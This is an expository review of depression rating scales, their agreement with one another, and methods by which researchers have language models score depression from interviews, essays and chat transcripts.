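# How well depression scores from large language models agree with questionnaires and clinicians

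## Depression measures and the idea of convergent validity

Depression is a mental disorder whose symptoms include low mood, loss of interest or pleasure, disturbed sleep and appetite, tiredness, guilt, poor concentration and thoughts of death. Doctors have no blood test for it, so they judge whether someone is depressed, and how badly, from what the person tells them and how the person looks and behaves. To turn this evidence into numbers, researchers mainly use questionnaires that people answer about themselves and rating scales that clinicians score from an interview.

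Some researchers now also use a large language model to score depression. Such a model is a program trained on a vast body of text to predict what comes next. It can then follow written instructions, including an instruction to rate how depressed the writer of a passage seems. This appeals to researchers because people already produce a great deal of text in interviews, diaries, therapy sessions and messages, and clinicians have no time to read and rate it all. To support the claim that the score measures depression, researchers usually correlate it with an established measure, called the criterion. How strongly a high correlation supports this claim depends on what the criterion contains and who produced it.

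### What people report about themselves

The PHQ-9 is the depression part of a longer screening form, the Patient Health Questionnaire. Kroenke, Spitzer and Williams (2001), in *The PHQ-9*, tested it on 6,000 patients in primary care and obstetrics-gynaecology clinics. Patients report how often, over the last two weeks, each of nine problems has bothered them:

1. little interest or pleasure in doing things
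2. feeling down, depressed or hopeless
3. sleeping too little or too much
4. tiredness
5. poor appetite or overeating
6. feeling bad about oneself
7. trouble concentrating
8. moving or speaking slowly, or being unusually restless
9. thoughts of being better off dead or of self-harm

Each answer scores 0 (not at all), 1 (several days), 2 (more than half the days) or 3 (nearly every day), so totals run from 0 to 27. A total of 0 to 4 counts as minimal depression, 5 to 9 as mild, 10 to 14 as moderate, 15 to 19 as moderately severe and 20 or more as severe. Kroenke and colleagues chose multiples of five partly because clinicians can remember them, and found that other cut points made no noticeable difference to their results.

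The PHQ-8 is the same questionnaire without the ninth item. Its maximum is 24, and its total carries no direct information about suicidal thoughts.

A PHQ-9 total of 10 is the usual cut-off for possible major depression. To test it, a psychologist or psychiatric social worker who had not seen the questionnaires interviewed 580 of the patients by telephone and diagnosed major depression in 41. Of these, 36 had scored 10 or more (a sensitivity of 88%). Of the 539 patients without major depression, 472 had scored below 10 (a specificity of 88%). Those are good figures for a one-page form, but only about a third of the 103 patients who reached the cut-off had major depression. Kroenke and colleagues also reported an AUC of 0.95, meaning a randomly chosen patient with major depression had a 95% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen patient without it.

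A low total does not rule out a diagnosis either. Voelker, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Association of depression symptom severity with short-term risk*, examined the records of 280,145 American adults with a recent diagnosis of major depressive disorder and a PHQ-9 score. About 27% scored between 0 and 4. Many of these low scorers had presumably improved, since about three quarters of all the patients had a record of antidepressant treatment. The PHQ-9 covers the previous two weeks, while the diagnosis could be months old.

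### What clinicians judge

The Hamilton scale, or HAM-D, dates from 1960 and is the most widely used clinician-rated depression scale. According to the reference sheet *Hamilton Depression Rating Scale (HDRS)* (2011), a clinician needs 20 to 30 minutes to rate 17 items covering the past week. Some items are scored from 0 to 2 and others from 0 to 4, for a maximum total of 52. A total of 7 or less is in the normal range, and clinical trials usually require at least 20 for entry.

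The clinician draws on more than the patient's words. On the item for depressed mood, a patient who admits to sadness only when asked gets 1 point, a patient who brings it up unprompted gets 2, and a patient whose face, posture, voice or tears show it gets 3. On the item for insight, a patient who denies being ill at all gets 2 points, a score that no self-report questionnaire could produce. In *Multidimensional voiceprint feature assessment system for identifying the depression*, which used a 24-item version of the scale, trained raters scored slowness, agitation and the bodily signs of anxiety by observing the patient, and collected information on work and activities from family or ward staff.

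The HAM-D also measures somewhat different symptoms from the PHQ-9. Hamilton designed it for hospital inpatients, and it emphasizes physical symptoms. Three of its items cover insomnia, but none covers oversleeping or overeating. Someone who sleeps and eats too much nearly every day therefore scores 6 points for those symptoms on the PHQ-9 and none on the HAM-D. Two of the HAM-D's 17 items measure anxiety, and they account for up to 8 of its 52 points. Because of these differences, two good measures of depression can disagree about a patient even when nobody has made a mistake.

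The Montgomery-Åsberg scale (MADRS) has ten items, and the clinician scores each from 0 to 6. In *A New Depression Scale Designed to be Sensitive to Change*, Montgomery and Åsberg (1979) started from a 65-item scale of psychiatric symptoms and picked the 17 items that were most common among 106 English and Swedish patients. They then kept the ten that changed most with treatment and best tracked overall change in 64 patients from studies of four antidepressants. Strokengine's *Montgomery Asberg Depression Rating Scale (MADRS)* lists apparent sadness and reported sadness as separate items, so the clinician records what is visible separately from what the patient says. Montgomery and Åsberg published no set questions for the items. Williams and Kobak later supplied some in *Development and reliability of a structured interview guide*, hoping that clinicians who asked the same questions would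 agree more often.

Unlike these item-by-item scales, the Clinical Global Impression of severity asks the clinician a single question: how mentally ill is this patient at this time, given your total experience with such patients? The answer runs from 1 (normal) to 7 (among the most extremely ill). Busner and Targum (2007), in *The Clinical Global Impressions Scale*, say the clinician should use everything available about the past seven days, including chart notes and the accounts of relatives or nurses. The seven points have no universally accepted scoring rules. In one worked example, a lawyer has had a month of early waking, guilt, tearfulness and low mood but keeps up her normal schedule, and they suggest a 4. For a 5, the illness would have to distinctly impair her work. The rating therefore mixes symptoms with how well the person is coping.

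A structured diagnostic interview, by contrast, produces a diagnosis. The interviewer asks fixed questions that follow the official criteria and then applies a rule. For major depression, the patient must have had at least five of nine symptoms during the same two weeks, including depressed mood or loss of interest or pleasure. Kroenke and colleagues used this type of interview as their criterion.

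| Measure | Who produces the score | From what | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHQ-9 | The person | Own recall of nine symptoms | 0–27 |
| PHQ-8 | The person | The same, without suicidal thoughts | 0–24 |
| HAM-D, 17 items | Clinician | Interview and observation, sometimes relatives or staff | 0–52 |
| MADRS | Clinician | Interview and observation | 0–60 |
| Clinical Global Impression, severity | Clinician | All available information | 1–7 |
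| Structured diagnostic interview | Trained interviewer | Answers to fixed questions | Diagnosis or none |

### Reliability, validity and correlation

Psychologists call depression a construct, meaning something they infer from signs because they can't observe it directly. They judge a measure of a construct by its reliability and its validity. Reliability is how consistently the measure gives the same result when someone repeats it or another rater applies it. Validity is how well the result reflects the construct. A measure can be reliable without being valid, as shoe size would be if it were used to measure depression.

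Most of the evidence on both consists of correlations. A Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. It ranges from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation. A Spearman correlation is the same calculation on ranks, so it shows how consistently two measures put people in the same order. *Approaches to denote treatment outcome* points out that we can't assume the steps between the Clinical Global Impression's seven categories are equal in size, so ranks suit that scale.

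Neither correlation reflects an offset, the average amount by which a rater scores people above or below the criterion. If a rater added 5 points to everyone's PHQ-9 total, the new scores would correlate perfectly with the PHQ-9 but would put every mildly depressed person at or above the cut-off.

The PHQ-9 has good reliability. When interviewers asked patients the nine questions again by telephone within 48 hours, Kroenke and colleagues found a correlation of 0.84 with the original answers and almost no offset between the averages (5.08 against 5.03). Cronbach's alpha, another index of reliability, rises towards 1 as the items of a scale vary more closely together. Palmer, Ker and colleagues (2024), in *Psychometric evaluation and linking of the PHQ-9, QIDS-C, and VQIDS-C*, found an alpha of 0.9 for the PHQ-9 in 2,156 patients, and 0.8 for a 16-item scale that clinicians completed.

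### Campbell and Fiske's matrix

Campbell and Fiske (1959) introduced the idea of convergent validity in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. They treated agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait as evidence of reliability if the methods are very similar, and as evidence of convergent validity if the methods are very different. The boundary is not sharp, because methods can be more or less independent.

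Campbell and Fiske argued that agreement between measures is not enough, because every score reflects both a trait and the method used to measure it, and the method can account for much of the score. They cite an old finding that ratings of teachers' intelligence and voice quality correlated at 0.63. The correlation more plausibly reflects raters' general liking for some teachers than a real link between intelligence and voice quality. A measure therefore also needs discriminant validity, meaning that it should agree less with measures of other things than with measures of its own target.

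To check both at once, a researcher measures at least two traits by at least two methods and puts all the correlations in a table. In this invented example, the traits are depression and anxiety, and the methods are a questionnaire and an interview. The values in brackets are reliabilities.

| | Depression, questionnaire | Anxiety, questionnaire | Depression, interview | Anxiety, interview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
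| Depression, questionnaire | (0.88) | | | |
| Anxiety, questionnaire | 0.60 | (0.86) | | |
| Depression, interview | 0.70 | 0.42 | (0.85) | |
| Anxiety, interview | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.50 | (0.82) |

The cells at 0.70 and 0.65, where the trait is the same and the method differs, show convergent validity. They should be clearly above zero and large enough to be interesting. The cells at 0.40 and 0.42, where trait and method both differ, should be the lowest in the table. They need not be zero, because depression and anxiety do occur together. About half of the patients in the records Voelker and colleagues studied also had an anxiety disorder.

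The correlations of 0.60 and 0.50 are between different traits measured by the same method. Ideally they should also be lower than the same-trait correlations of 0.70 and 0.65, as they are here. They are higher than 0.40 and 0.42, where both trait and method differ, because depression and anxiety look more alike when the same person fills in both forms at one sitting. Campbell and Fiske also required the traits to relate to one another in the same pattern whatever the method, but testing this takes at least three traits.

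If the depression interview's correlation with the anxiety questionnaire were 0.72 instead of 0.42, the interview would agree better with the anxiety questionnaire than with the depression questionnaire. There would then be little reason to call it a measure of depression in particular, although its correlation of 0.70 with the depression questionnaire would still look respectable on its own. Real cases can be worse. In data on schoolchildren from 1934, classmates' ratings of courtesy and of honesty correlated at 0.74, while their ratings of courtesy correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. Campbell and Fiske complained that researchers commonly published only the correlation between two methods of measuring one trait, which is a single cell of the matrix. A study that only correlates a language model's depression score with the PHQ-9 also reports just that one cell.

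A test of discriminant validity also depends on which other trait is chosen for comparison. Kroenke and colleagues found that the PHQ-9's correlation, in absolute value, was 0.73 with a short mental-health scale and only 0.33 with a scale of bodily pain. Patients completed all three scales themselves, so a shared method cannot explain the difference. But pain is easy to distinguish from depression, and anxiety would have been a harder test. Researchers can only show that a measure differs from the particular alternatives they try, so they can never fully establish discriminant validity.

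Unreliable measures and a narrow sample can also lower a correlation, even when the idea being tested is sound. If two measures have independent errors, their correlation should not exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities, which for the two depression measures in the example is √(0.88 × 0.85), or about 0.86. In a sample of only severely depressed people, depression varies little, so two measures of it tend to correlate less strongly. Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, report that researchers still use the 1959 guidelines widely, and criticise the guidelines for relying on raw correlations, which mix real relations with measurement error. They propose estimating the error from several indicators of each trait and comparing the correlations that remain once it is removed.

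Such a correction does not help if the methods were never independent. Campbell and Fiske wanted methods with no prior reason to share anything or, where that was impossible, as much variety as possible in the sources of data, the observers and the scoring. Even the test of the PHQ-9 against an interview falls somewhat short of this standard. The interviewers had not seen the questionnaires, but they spoke to the same patients within two days and took their diagnostic questions from the instrument that the PHQ adapts for self-completion. A language model can be even less independent of its criterion, for example when it scores the transcript of the same interview that the clinician rated. This can inflate agreement, a problem called criterion contamination.

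## How closely questionnaires and clinicians agree with each other

If a language model's depression scores correlate at 0.70 with the PHQ-9, we need to know how strongly the established measures correlate with each other to judge whether that is good. It would be unfair to expect a model's scores to match people's questionnaire scores more closely than a psychiatrist's ratings do.

### Questionnaires against clinicians' scales

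Many treatment trials measure depression with both a clinician's scale and a questionnaire, often the HAM-D and the Beck Depression Inventory (BDI). The BDI has 21 items and totals from 0 to 63, and its revised version is the BDI-II. *Concordance between self- and clinician ratings of depression during inpatient treatment* (Keller, Holtmann and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 12 studies in which the median correlation between the two measures was 0.58. It also cites a later meta-analysis of studies in adults that found a pooled correlation of 0.56 before treatment and 0.77 at the last assessment.

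Keller and colleagues saw a similar rise in 224 adolescent inpatients with moderate to severe depression. Before treatment, the patients' BDI-II totals correlated at 0.40 with clinicians' ratings on the CDRS-R, an interview scale for children and adolescents. Four weeks later the correlation was 0.72, and after 28 weeks it was 0.78.

The main reason is probably that the patients had become less alike. The trial admitted only adolescents above a cut-off on both scales, so they were all fairly severely depressed at the start. Some then improved and others did not, and the standard deviation of the BDI-II rose from 8.7 to 12.7 points in four weeks. Keller and colleagues suspect that the patients also came to see their various symptoms as one thing, because the items within each scale became more closely correlated. A wider spread of severity would have that effect too, so the two explanations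 are hard to separate.

Palmer and colleagues report a higher figure for the PHQ-9. They compared the questionnaire with the QIDS-C, a 16-item scale that clinicians complete, in patients who had both on the same day. They built a table for converting either total into the other, and the converted totals correlated at 0.80 to 0.81 with the real ones. The conditions favoured agreement, because the QIDS-C covers the same nine symptoms as the PHQ-9 and the patients ranged from hardly depressed to severely depressed. Palmer and colleagues had also removed 75 of 2,231 patients because their two totals differed by about ten points or more, which they took as a sign of invalid data. They acknowledge that some of these gaps may have reflected real differences between what patients felt and what clinicians saw.

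*Agreement and Divergence Between Clinician-Rated and Self-Report Measures of Depression Symptom Severity* (Rubene-Kesele, Dechantsreiter and colleagues, 2026) compares two questionnaires and two clinician-rated scales in the same 108 patients, who were entering a trial.

| Measures | Sample | Correlation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHQ-9 and BDI-II (both self-report) | 108 trial patients | 0.66 | Rubene-Kesele and colleagues |
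| MADRS and HAM-D (both clinician) | Same patients | 0.59 | Rubene-Kesele and colleagues |
| PHQ-9 and MADRS | Same patients | 0.55 | Rubene-Kesele and colleagues |
| BDI-II and HAM-D | Same patients | 0.38 | Rubene-Kesele and colleagues |
| BDI-II and CDRS-R, before treatment | 224 adolescent inpatients | 0.40 | Keller and colleagues |
| BDI-II and CDRS-R, after four weeks | 197 of the same patients | 0.72 | Keller and colleagues |
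| PHQ-9 and QIDS-C | 2,156 patients, wide range of severity | 0.80–0.81 | Palmer and colleagues |

The MADRS correlated only slightly more strongly with the other clinician-rated scale (0.59) than with the PHQ-9 (0.55). In a sample of 108, chance can shift such correlations by about 0.13 in either direction, so the difference means little. Still, the similarity of the two correlations is a reason not to assume that two clinician-rated scales are interchangeable, or that patients' misjudgements cause most of the disagreement between questionnaires and clinicians.

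### How well two clinicians agree

Clinicians using the same scale can agree very closely. *Reliability of the Hamilton Rating Scale for Depression* (2011), a meta-analysis covering 49 years of research, gives a pooled correlation of 0.94 between raters. The intraclass correlation, which also falls when one rater consistently scores higher than another, is just as high. These figures may overstate the scale's reliability, since only 409 of the 5,548 articles it collected reported any reliability coefficient, and researchers who check their raters may also train them better. When clinicians repeated the rating later, correlations ranged from 0.65 to 0.98 and tended to be lower after longer gaps.

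There is less evidence on the MADRS. In *Voice-Enabled Virtual Patients for Interactive Training in Standardized Clinical Assessment*, experts rating simulated patients reached an intraclass correlation of 0.90, but the 95% confidence interval is wide (0.68 to 0.99) because there were so few patients.

Clinicians can also agree fairly well on an overall impression if they have the same evidence. In *Measuring Depression Severity With Clinical Global Impression–Severity Scale Scores From Clinical Notes* (2026), three psychiatrists practised on 70 notes and then independently rated 77 others from 1 to 7. Their weighted kappa was 0.77 to 0.78, where 0 means raters agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 means they always agree. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses, which matters here because all three psychiatrists chose the same number for only 22 of the 77 notes. Experts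 can rate patients' own writing in the same way, as two psychology experts did with 209 essays in *Explaining GPTs' Schema of Depression* (Ganesan, Eijsbroek and colleagues, 2024).

Agreement was far lower when clinicians had to interview patients separately and make a diagnosis. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* describes tests of draft criteria for the fifth edition of the main American psychiatric manual. Two clinicians interviewed each patient on separate occasions, in their usual way and without knowing of any previous diagnosis. For major depression in adults, kappa was 0.28 (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.35) and ranged from 0.13 to 0.42 across four sites.

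A kappa of 0.28 is low. If two clinicians each diagnose major depression in 30% of patients, about the average for those sites, they would agree on 58% of patients by chance and on about 70% with a kappa of 0.28. Most of the patients they agree on would be ones neither considers depressed. The second clinician would confirm only about half of the first clinician's depression diagnoses.

The definition of major depression had not changed from the previous edition, so the wording of the criteria does not explain the disagreement. The clinicians agreed more closely on post-traumatic stress disorder, with a kappa of 0.67. One likely reason they disagreed about depression is that the trials deliberately included patients with several disorders. One clinician might attribute all of a patient's symptoms to post-traumatic stress, while another diagnosed depression as well. David Kupfer, who chaired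 the manual's task force, also told Psychiatric News (2012) that symptoms of depression and anxiety can fluctuate over several weeks, so some patients may have changed between interviews. In addition, because the diagnosis is yes or no, a small difference near the threshold counts as complete disagreement.

The high HAM-D figure and the low field-trial figure are compatible because trained raters can score the severity of depression consistently, while clinicians working separately often disagree about whether a patient has the disorder. The natural comparison for a model that scores an interview transcript is a second clinician who rates the same interview. Even an excellent clinician would agree less with a criterion from a different interview on another day.

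### Why good measures disagree

A patient knows how often she lay awake last week, while a clinician can see how slowly she moves and compare her with hundreds of other patients. *Psychological testing and psychological assessment* (2001), a review drawing on more than 125 meta-analyses and 800 samples, concludes that different assessment methods provide unique information and that clinicians who rely only on interviews tend to get an incomplete picture.

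Some of the differences between patients and clinicians are systematic. According to *Clinical research challenges posed by difficult-to-treat depression*, chronically depressed patients are often slower than their clinicians to notice an improvement, and older people tend to report milder symptoms than observers see. *Self-reports vs clinician ratings of efficacies of psychotherapies for depression*, a meta-analysis of 91 trials, also found that the effect of therapy was 0.12 standard deviations smaller in patients' reports than in clinicians' ratings. The gap was still 0.10 in trials where the clinicians did not know who had received the therapy, so clinicians' expectations can't easily explain all of it.

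Depression scales often list different symptoms, as the PHQ-9 and the HAM-D do. *The 52 symptoms of major depression* (2017) compared seven common scales and counted 52 distinct symptoms. Only 12% appear in all seven scales, and 40% appear in just one. The paper measures the overlap between two scales as the number of symptoms they share divided by the number that appear in either. For example, two scales that have ten symptoms each and share five cover 15 symptoms in total, so their overlap is 5/15, or 0.33. The average overlap among the seven scales was similar, at 0.36.

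Depression scales that cover different symptoms can still correlate well, because people with one symptom tend to have others. But two patients with the same total score may have different symptoms, and changing the scale can change which patient looks more depressed. Fried, Flake and Robinaugh argue in *Revisiting the theoretical and methodological foundations of depression measurement* that the evidence for the validity and reliability of depression measures is limited. A language model whose scores agree closely with one of these scales will also miss the symptoms that the scale leaves out.

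### What counts as a high correlation

A common rule of thumb is that two measures of the same thing should correlate above about 0.50 if they use the same method, such as two questionnaires, and above about 0.30 if they use different methods. These thresholds are conventions, and Campbell and Fiske set no figure. *Assessing the dimensionality of the EQ-HWB-25 alongside EQ-5D-5L, QOL-ACC and ASCOT*, which compares questionnaires on quality of life and wellbeing, instead uses the same numbers to grade strength, calling correlations below 0.3 weak, those from 0.3 up to 0.5 moderate and anything higher strong.

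For depression, 0.30 is a very low threshold, since even the worst pair in the table correlates at 0.38. A model that correlated at 0.35 with the PHQ-9 would pass, even though it would agree with the questionnaire less well than clinicians do in any of these samples.

It is better to compare the model with a human who rates the same people from the same material. When no such rating exists, the figures above give a rough guide. Questionnaires and clinicians' scales mostly correlate at about 0.4 to 0.6 among patients starting a trial, and at about 0.7 to 0.8 in samples that include both mild and severe depression. A correlation of 0.70 for a model would therefore be high among patients starting a trial but typical in a sample with a wider range of severity.

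### How unreliable scores lower a correlation

Classical test theory, which Palmer and colleagues used to check their scales, gives a formula for how far random error lowers a correlation. It treats an observed score as a true score plus unsystematic error. Here "true" means only free of random error, so a true score on a poor scale can still measure the wrong thing. The formula follows in three steps:

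1. If the errors are unrelated to each other and to the true scores, they add nothing to the covariance of the two measures, which is the extent to which they vary together. The observed scores therefore have the same covariance as the true scores.
2. Errors do make each set of scores more spread out. Reliability is the share of a measure's variance that comes from true scores, so the standard deviation of the true scores equals that of the observed scores times the square root of the reliability.
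3. A correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations. Putting the first two steps together gives:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

Palmer and colleagues report a Cronbach's alpha of 0.86 for a version of the PHQ-9 for adolescents and 0.90 for the standard form in adults. Two measures with these reliabilities can correlate at most about 0.88, the square root of 0.86 × 0.90. An observed correlation of 0.70 would then imply a correlation of about 0.80 (0.70 / 0.88) without measurement error.

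This correction explains little of the rise that Keller and colleagues found. The alphas of their two scales were 0.81 and 0.74 before treatment, and 0.92 and 0.89 four weeks later. The correction raises the correlation before treatment from 0.40 to 0.51, and the correlation four weeks later from 0.72 to 0.79.

The result also depends on which reliability a researcher puts into the formula. For the HAM-D, the 2011 meta-analysis gives an alpha of 0.79 but an agreement between raters of 0.94. If the other measure has a reliability of 0.90, an observed correlation of 0.70 becomes 0.83 using alpha and 0.76 using agreement between raters. Borrowing a reliability from another sample is also risky. *Understanding personalized dynamics to inform precision medicine* reports a HAM-D alpha of 0.52 in 255 inpatients at the start of their stay and 0.79 six weeks later.

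The formula also fails if the errors in the two measures are related. A patient who plays down her symptoms both on a questionnaire and in an interview, for example, lowers both scores. The observed correlation is then too high, and the correction raises it further.

### What a correlation of 0.70 means for one person

A corrected correlation describes error-free scores, which nobody has. To see how well a model's score predicts one person's PHQ-9 total, we need the observed correlation. If a straight line gives the best prediction, the typical size of a miss is:

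prediction error = standard deviation of the criterion × √(1 − r²)

With r = 0.70, the prediction error is still about 71% of what it would be if we guessed the average for everyone. In Palmer and colleagues' sample, the standard deviation of the PHQ-9 was 6.6 points, so the prediction error would be about 4.7 points on a scale from 0 to 27.

| Correlation with the PHQ-9 | Error as a share of the standard deviation | Error in PHQ-9 points |
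|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 6.6 |
| 0.50 | 87% | 5.7 |
| 0.60 | 80% | 5.3 |
| 0.70 | 71% | 4.7 |
| 0.80 | 60% | 4.0 |
| 0.90 | 44% | 2.9 |

Palmer and colleagues' results fit this calculation. When they estimated PHQ-9 totals from the QIDS-C, the correlation was 0.81 and the typical error was 4.0 points. Agreement on severity bands was modest, with a kappa of 0.39.

A predicted total of 12 is in the middle of the moderate band. If the errors follow a bell curve, an error of 4.7 points means that about two thirds of people with this prediction would actually score between 7 and 17, and 95% would score between about 3 and 21, a range that spans minimal to severe depression. Predicted scores could still be useful for comparing the averages of large groups, where individual errors largely cancel out, but they are a poor substitute for asking a person to fill in the form.

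Even 4.7 points is a best case, because it assumes that researchers have rescaled the model's scores to fit the PHQ-9 in that population. If they use the raw scores, any offset from the PHQ-9 adds to the error.

Correlations from different samples are hard to compare because a higher correlation does not always mean a smaller error. In Keller and colleagues' data, the correlation between clinicians' ratings and patients' BDI-II totals rose from 0.40 before treatment to 0.72 four weeks later. But the typical error in predicting a patient's BDI-II total from the clinician's rating would have been 8.0 points before treatment and 8.8 points four weeks later.

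## How a language model turns text into a depression score

Researchers get a depression score from a language model by giving it a text and an instruction, then converting its output into a number. The score depends partly on what the text reveals about each symptom, and some kinds of text reveal far more than others.

### What the texts contain

Most studies use one of five kinds of text:

- In essays about their mood, people choose what to mention. Ganesan and colleagues asked people whether they had been depressed over the last two weeks and had them write at least a paragraph. GPT-4, the OpenAI model that scored 955 of these essays, found an explicit mention of depressed mood in 96% of them and of lost interest in 54%. It found one of sleep in only 11%, of suicidal thoughts in 6% and of slowed or restless movement in 3%.
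- Interview transcripts depend on the interviewer's questions. Kebe, Girard and colleagues (2025), in *LLAMADRS*, used half-hour interviews in which trained staff went through the MADRS with psychiatric inpatients, so every symptom on the scale should come up. Many other studies use DAIC-WOZ, a public collection of 189 interviews by an animated character called Ellie, whom a hidden operator controls. Ellie starts with small talk, moves on to depression and post-traumatic stress, and ends on lighter topics, all in 5 to 20 minutes.
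- Diaries record daily life in the writer's own words, often over weeks, but nobody prompts the writer to mention appetite or concentration.
- Chats with a support app often contain unprompted remarks about mood and sleep, mixed with the app's replies. Tieleman, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue*, used people's first week of messages to Ash, a chatbot made by the company that employs all the paper's authors. Few of these people were well: 82% had a PHQ-9 total of 10 or more.
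- Clinical notes contain the clinician's observations and judgement but few of the patient's own words. They also exist only where a clinician has already seen the patient, which makes an automatic score less useful.

Social media posts usually contain less evidence of symptoms. Chen (2026), in *Structure vs. Chain-of-Thought*, had three models mark which of the nine PHQ-9 symptoms appeared in Reddit posts. The models marked about two symptoms per post in mental-health forums. In forums about stress, relationships and hardship, on average, fewer than half the posts had evidence of even one symptom.

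Any scoring method has trouble with symptoms that a person never mentions. Someone who says she sleeps well and someone who never mentions sleep may both have scored 0 on the questionnaire's sleep item, but only the first has given any evidence for that score. In *EviDial*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had a panel of language models check 343 people's interviews for evidence on eight symptoms each. The panel found sufficient evidence for 74% of the person-symptom pairs in Chinese psychiatric interviews scored on the HAM-D, but for only 2% in E-DAIC, an extended version of DAIC-WOZ.

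The standard was strict, which partly explains the 2%. Evidence had to fall within the questionnaire's time window, and ruling out a symptom required a denial of every part of it, such as both sleeping too little and sleeping too much. But when Xu and colleagues had three models judge whether a symptom was present in 87 of the pairs, 69% to 97% of the correct answers lacked sufficient support in the transcript, depending on the model and the prompt. A model can be right without that support by inferring one symptom from another or by giving the answer that fits most people.

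A model can also underestimate symptoms that an interview doesn't bring up. *Using Large Language Models to Measure Symptom Severity in Patients At Risk* (2025) found this tendency for symptoms such as depression and guilt in open-ended interviews with people at high risk of schizophrenia.

### Prompting item by item

The simplest way to score a text is to ask the model to fill in a questionnaire on the writer's behalf. Ganesan and colleagues gave GPT-4 the names of the nine PHQ-9 items and three steps to follow:

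1. Record only the symptoms that the text clearly states, quote the words that show each one, and score it from 0 to 3.
2. Estimate a score for every remaining symptom, taking into account how severe the stated ones are.
3. Add up the nine scores and name a severity category.

In their sample essay, the writer feels overwhelmed by carrying all the domestic and financial responsibilities. The writer resents getting too little help, is annoyed at having let this continue, and avoids talking to people for fear of losing composure. GPT-4 returned these scores:

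| Symptom | Step | Evidence or reason in the output | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depressed mood | Stated | "I feel overwhelmed" | 2 |
| Worthlessness or guilt | Stated | "annoyed with myself for allowing it to continue" | 2 |
| Poor concentration | Stated | "my emotions are unpredictable" | 0 |
| Loss of interest | Estimated | Overall tone of hopelessness and resentment | 1 |
| Sleep | Estimated | Stress may affect sleep | 1 |
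| Fatigue | Estimated | Feeling overwhelmed could imply mental fatigue | 1 |
| Appetite | Estimated | Stress often affects eating | 1 |
| Slowed or restless movement | Estimated | Avoiding people may suggest withdrawal | 1 |
| Suicidal thoughts | Estimated | No mention | 0 |
| Total | | | 9 |

Five of the nine points are for symptoms the writer never mentioned. Without them the total would be 4, which is in the minimal band. The output is also inconsistent in how it scores symptoms the writer didn't mention. The essay mentions neither sleep nor suicide, but it gets 1 for sleep and 0 for suicidal thoughts. The quotation for concentration is about emotions, so it doesn't support any score on that item.

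GPT-4 labelled the total of 9 "Moderate", although a 9 on the PHQ-9 is mild. The prompt listed the category names without their cut-offs. It also defined an item score of 3 as high severity, whereas on the PHQ-9 a 3 means the symptom is present nearly every day. A mild but daily symptom should therefore get a 3 on the questionnaire but might get a lower score under this prompt.

The format lets a reader spot such problems by checking each quotation and separating stated symptoms from guesses. *"Mirror" Large Language Model Evaluations of Depression are Criterion Contaminated* (2025) describes a similar prompt that also asks for a confidence rating. Models rated their confidence at 7 to 9 for symptoms that someone reported directly and 4 to 6 for symptoms the models had to infer.

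Ganesan and colleagues set GPT-4's temperature, which controls the randomness of its word choices, to 0 so that it would always pick the most likely word. They still had to correct 59 of 956 outputs by hand. In some of these, GPT-4 had renamed a symptom or added one that isn't on the PHQ-9, such as financial worries.

### Reading the answer probabilities

A language model writes by computing a probability for each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next and choosing one of these tokens. The chosen answer doesn't show how likely the alternatives were. Researchers who can see the probabilities can use them to calculate the score.

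Lin (2026), in *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, used token probabilities to score depression with 11 models that ran on a local computer. Each prompt contained an interview transcript, one PHQ-8 item and the four possible answers. Lin began the model's reply with "Answer:", so that the next token should be a score, and recorded the probabilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3. Some probability always goes to other tokens, so Lin rescaled the four to add up to 1. For example, raw probabilities of 0.20, 0.32, 0.12 and 0.16 add up to 0.80, and dividing each by 0.80 gives 0.25, 0.40, 0.15 and 0.20.

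There are two common ways to turn these four numbers into an item score. One takes the most likely option, which here is 1. The other takes the expected value, which is each score multiplied by its probability:

expected score = Σ k × p(k) = (0 × 0.25) + (1 × 0.40) + (2 × 0.15) + (3 × 0.20) = 1.3

If all eight items had these probabilities, the PHQ-8 total would be 8 using the most likely option and 10.4 using the expected value. With the usual cut-off of 10, the person would screen positive only if the expected value were used.

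The expected value takes the probability of every score into account, so it can rank two people who have the same total based on their most likely scores. Suppose another person's probabilities for scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3 are 0.05, 0.45, 0.35 and 0.15 on every item. The most likely score is still 1, so the total is again 8, but the expected total rises to 12.8.

Expected scores can also overstate symptoms. If a transcript contains nothing about a symptom and the model gives each of the four answers, 0 to 3, a probability of 0.25, the expected score for that item is 1.5. Eight such items total 12, so a person could screen positive even though the transcript contained no information about any symptom. Any probability given to 1, 2 or 3 also raises the expected score above 0, so even people with no symptoms tend to get a few points.

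Lin also had the models give a single total from 0 to 24. If a model writes numbers one digit at a time, the probability of "1" includes cases where the model would go on to write "12". The probability of a total of 1 is then the probability of "1" multiplied by the probability that no further digit follows.

Researchers can also apply the expected-value rule to trained models. *SIGMA* (2026) describes a model that predicts the eight PHQ-8 items from an interview and adds up their expected scores.

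A depression score depends on the model, the wording of the prompt, the answer format and the scoring rule. Lin compared 880 combinations of these choices, called configurations. One wording told the model to score any symptom that the interview didn't cover as "Not at all", while another told it to use indirect cues such as tone and avoidance. Under the first wording, the five estimated points in Ganesan and colleagues' sample should disappear.

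### Splitting an interview among several calls

Models can overlook relevant passages in the middle of a long input, such as the transcript of an hour-long interview. Some researchers therefore prompt the model separately for each symptom and add up the scores themselves.

Kebe and colleagues had a model cut each transcript into segments, one for each of the ten MADRS items. Another model then scored each segment, using a definition of the item, descriptions of the severity levels and worked examples. For most of the 25 models tested, the sum of the item scores was closer to the clinical rater's total than the total the model gave directly. With Qwen 2.5 72B, for example, the average error fell from 5.5 to 3.8 points on the 60-point scale.

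Scoring items separately may not be the only reason item sums did better than direct totals in Kebe and colleagues' study. The model received only the relevant segment when scoring an item, but the whole transcript when giving a total. The study also counted an unusable answer as the largest possible error, and models that write out long reasoning produced many more of these when asked for a total. In Lin's comparison, where both methods used the same transcripts and answers in digits, item sums and direct totals ranked people equally well, with a median AUC of 0.78 for each.

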